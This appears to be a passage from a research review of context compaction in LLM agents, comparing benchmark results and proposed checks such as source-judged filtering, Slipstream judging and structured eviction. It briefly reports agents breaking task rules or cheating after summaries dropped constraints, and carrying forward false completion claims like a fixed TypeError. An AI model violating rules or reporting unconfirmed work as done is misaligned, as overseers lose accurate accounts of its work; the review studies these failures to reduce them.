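Min and Chen compared summaries with full history. Their agents made three attempts at each of 168 AppWorld tasks and 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which covers work with documents, spreadsheets and email. The harness compacted the history with OpenClaw's prompt at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench.

| Benchmark and model | Average success: full history | Average success: summaries | Solved in all three runs: full history | Solved in all three runs: summaries |
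|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.3% | 74.8% | 73.8% | 55.4% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1% | 78.9% | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82.1% | 84.2% | 72.6% | 74.7% |

Summaries did no worse than full history in the last row, even at the smallest limit. The apparent gain is only about 6 of 285 runs, so it is better read as no difference. On AppWorld, most of the loss came from hard tasks. Summaries lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average success by 1.8 points on easy tasks and 12.7 points on hard ones.

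None of these tasks needed compaction, because the agents' longest inputs with full history averaged 7,000 to 14,000 tokens, which fit easily in current models' context windows. A tiny limit also makes recovery harder. An agent with a 160,000-token limit can reread several files after a compaction, but one with a 4,096-token limit may trigger the next compaction by doing so. GPT-5.6 Luna took 18.6 steps per AppWorld task with summaries and 12.1 without, and the summaries increased total token use by 16%.

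In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested MiniMax-M3 on 147 AppWorld tasks at different token limits. Average success fell as the limit shrank, more sharply on longer tasks. Truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better at limits of about 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries were clearly better only at the tightest limit, with 72.8% against 42.2%.

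If truncation does just as well as summarization, the older history kept in the summaries gave the agent no net advantage. One reason might be that summaries can add misleading entries, which truncation cannot do. A simpler one is that AppWorld agents can look up most facts again, so old history is worth less there. But summaries did better in Min and Chen's tests, where MiniMax-M3 at 4,096 tokens succeeded in 74.8% of runs with summaries and 62.7% with truncation. The two studies used different AppWorld tasks, but that may not fully explain the disagreement.

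### Agents become less reliable before they become incapable

Average success understates the harm for anyone who needs an agent to work every time. With compaction, GPT-5.6 Luna's average success on AppWorld fell by 7.3 points, while the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 14.3 points.

The published figures imply that at least 19% of tasks had mixed results with compaction, compared with at most 17% without it. These are tasks that the agent solved in one or two of three attempts, so each counts as one third or two thirds of a success. Together they contributed 12.5 points to the average with compaction and 5.5 points without it (84.1 minus 78.6).

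*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with both models on 90 other AppWorld tasks. As the limit shrank, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once. The agent could still solve most of the affected tasks, but no longer in every run.

Some of the harm appears immediately after compaction. In their truncation study, Min and colleagues restored the agent's state at 590 compaction boundaries and let it take up to five actions, working from either the raw history since the previous boundary or the summary that replaced it. Agents given the summary averaged 0.108 more blocked or failed actions at the first step, or about one more for every nine compactions. They also repeated earlier tool calls more often.

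Another test sampled ten possible next actions at the point where a run had ended. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent chose to finish in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% with full history and 77.2% with truncated history. So even a summary that accurately lists the completed steps may leave an agent unsure whether it is done.

### A few compactions do most of the damage

The study of counterfactual continuations also measured the effect of a single compaction. At each of 197 compaction boundaries, Min and colleagues restored the environment and ran the agent to the end nine times from the context just before compaction and nine times from the summary. They turned off all later compaction, so the two groups of runs differed only in whether the summary had replaced that context.

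| Effect of the compaction | Boundaries, out of 197 |
|---|---|
| Longer continuation | 151 |
| More than five extra steps | 12 |
| Lower success rate | 47 |
| Success rate lower by more than 50 points | 11 |

With only nine runs on each side of the comparison, some of the smaller differences must be due to chance. Still, most compactions made the agent do a little extra work, and a few left it with little chance of success. Of the 15 failed runs examined, 12 contained compactions that lowered the success rate, usually only one or two per run. So did 22 of the 67 successful runs, where the agent recovered or got lucky.

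Min and colleagues prove that these separate losses add up to the total. Let d(t) be the success rate from the context just before boundary t, minus the success rate from the summary, with no later compaction in either case. Then:

```
success with compaction
  = success without compaction - expected sum of d(t) over all boundaries
```

This works because the agent's expected success changes on average only when a summary replaces its context. Between summaries, gains and losses from chance average out.

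The formula allows a rough comparison between studies. Min and Chen's training runs averaged about 2.5 compactions each. If their test runs were similar, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 3 points per compaction, for a total of 7.3. At that rate, fifteen compactions would lower its score by about 45 points. But GPT-5.4 showed no decline in Salle and colleagues' runs with 16 or more compactions. Their benchmarks give partial credit, so the points aren't equivalent, but each compaction evidently did far less harm in those runs.

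### CompAct-Bench probably overstates the loss

The average of 56.7% in CompAct-Bench covers 79 web-search tasks, 96 software repairs and 25 tasks in an office-style workspace. Claude Opus 4.8 did the search and repair tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex did the workspace tasks. Chen and colleagues compacted a successful run of each task once, at one quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The agent then continued three times from each of the twelve summaries.

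Several features of the design make the loss look larger than ordinary compaction would cause:

- **The agent had few actions left.** It could take only as many as the original successful run had still needed. More than 90% of failures in each domain used up this allowance. Successful continuations used a median of 86% of it on coding and 93% on workspace tasks, so slightly slower agents would often have failed. An agent with its full history might also have run out at times, but the main comparison includes no such control.
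- **The screening selected lucky runs.** An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it three times in a row. It would then fail one rerun in five without any compaction.
- **The histories were short.** Coding histories averaged 2,300 to 5,500 tokens at the boundary. Cutting them to a tenth left only a few hundred tokens.

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the failures, because the agent had solved each task three times. This is a fair response to the second point but not the first.

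The comparison between summarizing models is more convincing because all the models worked under the same conditions. The agent succeeded 68.5% of the time with Claude Opus 5's summaries and 46.0% with Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro's, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Summary quality can therefore make a large difference, even if 56.7% is a poor estimate of the average harm.

### What the agent can look up again

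The location of the agent's progress explains some of the disagreement between studies. Chen and colleagues' test of agents with neither history nor summary, in which coding agents kept the partly edited code, covered search tasks as well:

| Point of compaction | Search: no summary | Search: with summary | Coding: no summary | Coding: with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
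| 50% | 15.4% | 42.6% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 34.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Compaction can erase more of a search agent's work as the task goes on, because its findings exist only in its context, whereas a coding agent's edits stay in the files. When working from a summary, the coding agent succeeded 86.9% of the time if it had already edited the code before compaction and 53.0% of the time if it hadn't.

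Salle and colleagues call their benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because, as in the coding tasks, the goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and most of the agent's work is on disk. As a contrast, they cite a GPT-5 agent that scored 70.5 with compaction on a web-search benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. OOLONG-Pairs may be very hard for GPT-5 even without compaction, so the contrast doesn't isolate compaction's effect.

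But being able to look things up again isn't enough by itself to protect an agent from compaction. AppWorld agents can also repeat their queries, and compaction still hurt them. They had much less room to repeat queries, and each extra step brought them closer to the 50-step limit in Min and Chen's tests.

Keeping the original task in the context can't explain why some studies found smaller losses than others. CompAct-Bench kept it, as did Min and Chen, and both found larger losses than Salle and colleagues, who found little loss even though OpenCode removed it. Presumably OpenCode's summaries nearly always restated the goal, even when they omitted the rules.

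### Harm that the score doesn't count

An agent can forget a rule without its score falling, so Salle and colleagues rescored their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of each task's average however often the agent compacted, but the new scores fell from 0.03 below average with no compaction to 0.28 below with 32 or more compactions. However, longer runs also give an agent more time to break a rule, and each group contained at most three violations per model.

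Salle and colleagues also tested the connection between dropped rules and violations more directly, using ProgramBench runs in which the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction. The agent broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped that rule, compared with 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. In real Claude Code sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could easily be chance, and the researchers don't claim that dropped rules cause violations.

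The paper's main text goes too far in arguing that lost rules can't explain when an agent starts to cheat because cheating began before the first compaction. That fits Claude Opus 4.6, which broke its first rule before any compaction in 10 of 12 violating runs. But according to the paper's appendix, GPT-5.4 did so in only 1 of 11, and in 9 of the other 10 its latest summary no longer contained the rule it broke. Lost rules may have caused those violations, but GPT-5.4's summaries drop rules so often that the timing doesn't establish this.

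### Which tests trace a false claim?

Only Min and Chen trace a summary entry to the action that made a run fail. Some of those runs might have failed even without compaction, since GPT-5.6 Luna failed 15.9% of its AppWorld test runs with full history.

The other studies come less close:

- Chen and colleagues show which summary errors and agent behaviors occur together in failed runs, but not that one caused the other.
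- Min and colleagues, in the study of single compactions, can say which compaction lowered the success rate. Their overall counts don't separate summaries that said something false from summaries that left something out.
- Min and colleagues, in the truncation study, measure success, errors and repeated actions. They acknowledge that omitted information, distorted progress or poor use of a good summary could each explain the results.
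- Salle and colleagues measure task scores and lost rules. In the Claude Code sessions, summaries failed to preserve 51 of 269 user instructions but contradicted only 3 of them.

The figure of 3 in 269 covers what users asked for, which a compressor can copy from their messages. It is weak evidence of how often summaries misstate what the agent found or finished.

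## Checks that can stop a false claim from being carried forward

Developers have proposed checks for every step by which a false claim becomes accepted as fact, but researchers have tested only some of them, mostly by measuring task success. A check can improve task success by restoring forgotten facts as well as by removing false ones, so the improvement doesn't show how many false claims the check stopped. Most of the gains also come from tests with small models or small context limits. Salle and colleagues, who used larger limits, found no method that consistently beat default summaries.

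### Choosing when to summarize

The earliest check happens before a summary is written. Most harnesses compact when the history reaches a set length, even if the agent is halfway through testing an idea. Li and colleagues instead let the model decide when to compact. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to judge whether a subtask has finished or the work is converging on an answer, and the model has to quote evidence from its history. If the model is stuck or in the middle of a derivation, the harness does not compact.

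The timing of compaction seems to matter. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, summarized its work on competition math at fixed intervals, its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Letting it choose when to summarize raised its accuracy from 41.4% to 45.5%. On web-search tasks, agents that chose when to summarize scored 5 to 9 points higher than agents without compaction and cost 30% to 70% less per question.

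This might have helped in the school task, where compaction came before the agent ruled out Emmanuel College. But an agent that wrongly concludes it has fixed a bug will report the subtask as finished. The quoted evidence supports only the decision to compact, and nothing checks the entries the model then writes.

### Deleting entries that have no source

Source-Judged Compaction, the method Min and Chen propose, checks the summary before the agent reads it. It leaves the agent and the compressor unchanged and runs at every boundary:

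1. The compressor writes its summary as usual, and the filter splits it into entries, one per bullet point.
2. For each entry, a keyword search finds the three most relevant passages in the environment outputs. The filter pools the passages for all entries.
3. Jev, the judging model, reads the entries, the pooled passages, the previous summary, the task and the latest interaction. It estimates the probability that each entry contains information from an environment output or the previous summary, "rather than only plans, decisions, or readings of the task".
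4. The filter deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and keeps the rest word for word.

In the earlier notation, with J(b) for the score of entry b, the new summary is:

```
M(t) = the entries b in C(P, M(t-1), H(t), R(t)) with J(b) >= 0.5
```

The agent continues from this shorter summary, which the compressor receives as M(t-1) at the next boundary. Repeating the check matters because the compressor writes about four new unsupported decisions and TODOs at each boundary.

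Min and Chen compared filtered summaries with OpenClaw's ordinary ones. They first used Jev as the judge, then the compressor's own model. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary summaries | Filtered by Jev | Filtered by the compressor's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
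| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

With Jev, the gains range from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The largest, a net 15 tasks out of 168, recovers about 60% of what GPT-5.6 Luna had lost to compaction on AppWorld. The smallest, 2 tasks out of 95, could easily be due to chance. Average success rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and fell by 1.0 in the fourth.

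The filter is also cheap. Jev's requests cost less than $0.002 per task, and the shorter summaries reduced the total token use of the agent and compressor by 1.3% to 8.0%.

When the compressor's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged its own summaries, the results were worse than with no filter in three of the four settings. One likely reason is that its judgments were inconsistent. When Min and Chen sent the same 40 requests five times, Luna changed its answer for 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev. Both judges deleted similar shares of the summaries, so the gains with Jev probably don't come from shorter summaries alone.

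It is less clear how much of the gain came from removing harmful claims. On ten AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in every run with the filter and failed at least twice without it. Min and Chen traced the failures to an unsupported entry in only four of those tasks.

### What the source filter misses

The filter keeps a wrong conclusion drawn from a real observation because the conclusion has a source. A source score can't test whether an entry is true either, since supported and unsupported entries in Min and Chen's sample were about equally likely to be correct. Judging directly whether an entry is correct is harder than judging whether it is supported. Given one correct and one incorrect entry, Jev would score the correct one higher about 73% of the time, though this figure is rough because the sample had only 24 incorrect entries. It could tell supported entries from unsupported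 ones about 91% of the time.

The filter is also unlikely to correct its own mistakes later, because it accepts the previous summary as a source. In the TypeError job, Jev should delete "Fixed the TypeError in main.py" at the first boundary if it detects the failed test. If Jev keeps the entry then, it will probably keep it at the second boundary too.

Some deletions do harm. On one AppWorld task, the filter removed a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out this restriction again from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed two of three runs.

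That recovery was possible only because the instruction had stayed in the context. The filter kept at most 12.8% of entries under "Pending user asks". Dropping the others is safe when they repeat an instruction that is still visible. In OpenCode, where the summary replaces the original prompt, the same rule could delete the agent's only record of its task. Min and Chen say that user messages would have to count as a source in longer conversations, but they haven't tested this.

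### Comparing the summary with the agent's next steps

An ordinary harness pauses the agent while the compressor works. *Slipstream* lets the agent continue on its full history, so the agent takes a few steps that the new summary could not have influenced. Chen and colleagues use these steps to test the summary. On average, the agent completed 2.1 steps during each compaction on web-search tasks and 3.7 on coding tasks.

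A judge then reads the summary and the new steps, but not the old history. It gives two scores from 0 to 10. Plan alignment measures whether the steps pursue what the summary lists as unfinished. Information preservation measures whether the summary contains the facts that the steps rely on. The harness accepts the summary if it scores well enough:

```
score = (plan alignment + information preservation) / 2
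accept if score >= 7
```

If a summary is accepted, the agent continues from it with the new steps attached word for word. If it is rejected, the harness pauses the agent and repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis and the new steps. If the repair fails, the harness uses ordinary compaction instead.

In one search, the summary dropped Tom and listed only Declan and Brian for verification. If the agent had kept its full history, it would have continued checking Tom, and the judge could have seen the mismatch immediately.

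Chen and colleagues tested two models on web search and coding, with three compaction thresholds for each combination. Accuracy rose in all twelve settings, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web search and 2.6 to 8.8 on coding. Total time fell by 11.3% to 39.7% because the agent no longer waited for summaries. The web-search percentages are consistent with a sample of 150 questions, which would make the smallest gain two questions.

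In the setting where the team tried it, continuing to work without the judge saved most of the time but left accuracy close to that of ordinary compaction, so the judge seems responsible for the accuracy gain. Judges with 2 and 3 billion parameters kept most of the improvement, so the judge doesn't have to be a strong model.

Gains of up to 8.8 points are plausible even though the judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries on coding tasks. The default compaction threshold was about a fifth of the average history, which suggests around five compactions per task. At those rates, 24% to 36% of tasks would have at least one rejected summary.

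The method can miss an error in several ways:

- **It may surface too late.** Among the coding errors Chen and colleagues studied, 88% had visibly changed the agent's behavior within three steps. The rest took longer, and a check that has already finished cannot catch them.
- **The average can hide a problem.** A summary that scores 10 for its plan and 4 for its facts still passes, although a 4 means that key information is missing.
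- **The agent may share the false belief.** In the school task, the agent's next steps would probably have been more searches for gold-rush towns, which match a summary that treats the gold rush as part of the task.

The last problem is the most serious for claims like TEA. Slipstream can expose errors the compressor adds, but it has no independent evidence against errors the agent already treats as true. Most compaction failures in these workloads were omissions, so most of the measured gain probably came from restoring lost information.

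### Removing history without rewriting it

Semenov and Dorofeev's system, Context Window Lifecycle, does not use a compressor. The agent divides its work into episodes as it goes. Exploratory episodes gather information, for instance by reading files. Action episodes change something, and the agent lists the exploratory episodes each one depended on.

When the context exceeds a limit, ordinary code removes material in a fixed order. It starts with the oldest finished action episode, assuming the action's results are still in the files. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that depended on it. It first strips an episode's bulky output, such as search results, then its file contents and command output, and finally removes the rest of the episode. It never removes the user's messages.

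GPT-5.4 worked through each of four benchmarks in one long session with an 80,000-token limit. Semenov and Dorofeev compared this with the usual procedure, a fresh session for every task.

| Benchmark | One long session with eviction | Fresh session per task |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 68.25% | 68.40% |
| SWE Bench Lite (50 tasks) | 43.00% | 40.00% |
| Recovery Bench | 66.80% | 69.75% |
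| LongCLI Bench | 20.00% | 20.00% |

The long Terminal Bench session processed more than 80 million tokens for about $55 with no clear loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that old material didn't confuse the agent. But the tasks were independent, so an agent that forgot everything between them could have done equally well. Also, none of the four comparisons includes summaries.

The only comparison of eviction with summaries is a small case study on three code repositories. Agents using either method finished the tasks on two of them. On the third, the Linux kernel, the agent with summaries had to look up structural details again, while the agent with eviction got stuck in a loop and needed a person's help. Eviction cost 23% less overall.

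Keeping selected parts of the raw history can also work less well than summarizing it. Min and Chen tested a different method, in which Jev decides which tool calls and results to keep. The share of tasks solved in all three runs was 2.4 to 20.3 percentage points lower with this method than with ordinary summaries.

Semenov and Dorofeev claim that their design rules out hallucinations caused by compression. This is true of the removal step, but the agent writes a description whenever it finishes an exploration, and only that description survives full removal. If the agent writes "the guard needs TEA", that claim remains after the evidence is removed. A failed test inside an action episode is also among the first things removed, even though the edited file doesn't show that the test failed.

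### Exit codes and labels

In *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, Tamba recommends storing every command's exit code alongside its output. The harness would then have to recheck any result with a nonzero code or mark it as unconfirmed. This would add very little overhead, but Tamba hasn't tested it. It would also raise false alarms, because some harmless commands, such as a text search that finds nothing, return a nonzero code.

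Tamba also proposes different levels of confidence for claims based on terminal output and claims based on saved files. Applied to the two queries in Tamba's case, the labels might look like this:

| Label | Summary entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "Results for A1 and A2 appeared in the terminal" | Command output |
| Inferred | "A1 and A2 are complete" | The compressor's reading of that output |
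| Verified | "The output file contains A1 and A2" | Reading the file |

The third entry would have been false, and the compressor would have had to open the file to write it accurately. It is hard to decide what should assign the labels, because a compressor that writes "Answer Identified" above an unconfirmed school could just as easily label it "verified". Ordinary code can reliably attach a tool's name and exit code to raw output, but it can't easily determine what evidence supports a sentence in a summary.

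In related work on long-term memory, labels don't establish whether a stored statement is true. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) separates observations, attributed reports and hypotheses, but its mechanism doesn't determine whether a statement is true. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains traceable after someone cancels the booking.

A label is more useful when it changes what the agent may do with a claim. Veracium, a memory library described in *Ground Truth First* (2026), never lets an agent assert a fact that only third parties support. Such a fact can appear only as an unverified claim. A statement that combines several sources gets the trust level of its least trusted source, so summarizing an outside claim cannot make it look more reliable. This could have helped with the spam pages about the seven-letter critic, but the library's tests cover small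 fictional scenarios, not compaction during a task.

Even accurate labels don't always help. In CompAct-Bench, they seem to have helped agents drop Dana G. Smith, but caveats about Emmanuel College didn't lead agents to the right school.

### Keeping the raw history within reach

A harness can keep the evidence on disk even when it no longer fits in the context. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, does this by default. According to the company's *Context Compression and Caching*, Hermes archives the turns that a summary replaces and has a tool for searching them. Ordinary code also copies file paths, error messages and other identifiers into the summary word for word.

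Storing the original evidence helps only if the agent checks it, and a history file brought no clear benefit in Salle and colleagues' tests. Nous Research reports better recall when its summaries are paired with recovery from the archive, but recall of known facts doesn't measure whether an agent notices that a summary is wrong.

In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a model answers from summaries when they contain the explicit answer and otherwise starts a slower search of the underlying records. This should help when the summary leaves something out. But if the summary states a false claim outright, the model would normally treat it as an explicit answer and skip the search.

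A harness could also use the archive at the next compaction, by giving the compressor the old observations along with the old summary. The later Continual Harness for games does something similar. But the model then has to reread old history, which compaction was supposed to avoid.

### Checking a claim before acting on it

The most direct check is to observe the environment again, by opening a file, rerunning a test or reading the game's memory. The agent can't do this for every entry in its summary. OpenClaw's summaries on AppWorld averaged about 40 entries, while a task took about 19 steps. Checking only the decisions and TODOs would still take about ten extra steps per compaction, so the agent has to choose which entries to check.

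*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how well agents choose which memories to check. Each agent inherited six one-line memories about a business and could check the source records of two. One memory prohibited a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. Checking that memory's source returned both the original record and the newer one, so one check was enough to discover the change.

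In the first run, six models from the Claude and GPT families checked the prohibition in about one episode in five and followed the outdated memory in 116 of 150 decisions. Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the critical record, and decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agents evidently could use the correction when they saw it, but they had usually chosen to check other records.

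Forcing the right check worked, but it isn't a usable remedy because it requires knowing in advance which claim is wrong. A general rule to "prefer memories that state a limit on a candidate direction" also worked. In a related scenario, it raised correct decisions by 89.3 points with the same two checks. Showing the date of the latest source record did not materially change what agents checked.

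These memories were true when written, but many false summary entries are wrong from the start. The rule also suited a scenario in which a prohibition blocked the most tempting action. It wouldn't prompt an agent to recheck "Fixed the TypeError". A rule about finished work, such as "check that a step succeeded before building on it", might do so, but it would need its own test.

An agent can also choose which conclusions to recheck by recording what each one depends on and checking it again when a dependency changes. For example, the conclusion that "the tests pass" would need a new check after any edit to main.py. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that this method was nearly as safe as checking everything, with 37% fewer verification calls in its main setting. It works only to the extent that the agent recorded the dependencies, which a careless summary leaves out.

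### Warnings and second opinions

Hermes begins every summary with a notice that tells the agent to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". Min and Chen quote this as a sign that developers have run into the problem, but they don't test whether the notice helps.

The notice addresses plans more than facts. It could discourage an agent from carrying out an invented TODO, but an agent that treats "Fixed the TypeError in main.py" as background can still believe it. General warnings can also backfire, as Peters and Chin-Yee found when they told models to avoid inaccuracies.

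A second model used as a critic has a similar weakness if it reads the same summary, as Gemini's critic did. The more successful judges had other evidence. Jev had environment outputs, and Slipstream's judge had steps that the agent took using its full history.

Using a different model as the judge may also help, but the results are mixed. Slipstream improved accuracy even when the agent's own model was the judge, while Min and Chen's filter usually needed Jev.

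### The killed script, check by check

Suppose the summary in Tamba's case contains "A1 and A2 completed", followed by their values, but the harness received exit code 143 and the output file contains no successful results.

| Check | Tested with agents? | Would it catch the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses when to summarize | Yes | No. It might delay the summary but wouldn't examine it. |
| Source-Judged Compaction | Yes | Probably not. The values came from the terminal, so the entry has a source. |
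| Slipstream | Yes | Only if the agent opens the file or reruns the script in its next few steps. |
| Structured eviction | Yes, but hardly compared with summaries | No compressor would write the entry, but the agent could make the same claim in an episode description. |
| Exit codes kept with results | No, only proposed | Yes. Code 143 would mark both results as unconfirmed. |
| Labels for observed, inferred and verified | Related labels, in long-term memory | Only if the label separates seeing a result from saving it. |
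| Full history on disk | Yes, without a clear benefit | Only if the agent searches for how the script ended. |
| Checking the source before acting | Yes, in a constructed scenario | Yes. The output file contains no successful results. |
| Hermes notice | No reported test | Probably not. The agent could still accept the results as background facts. |
| Critic that reads the same summary | Used in the Gemini runs, with no count of errors caught | Probably not. A separate Claude chat accepted the results. |

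Two of these checks work well together. The exit code takes almost no space to keep and would distinguish A1 and A2 from the other entries, so the next session would need to open only one file.

The exit code would not be enough if the script had handled its errors differently. A script can write eleven HTTP 400 responses to the file and still end with exit code 0. A summary that listed the queries as completed would then look correct, and the agent would have to open the file to find out that they had failed.
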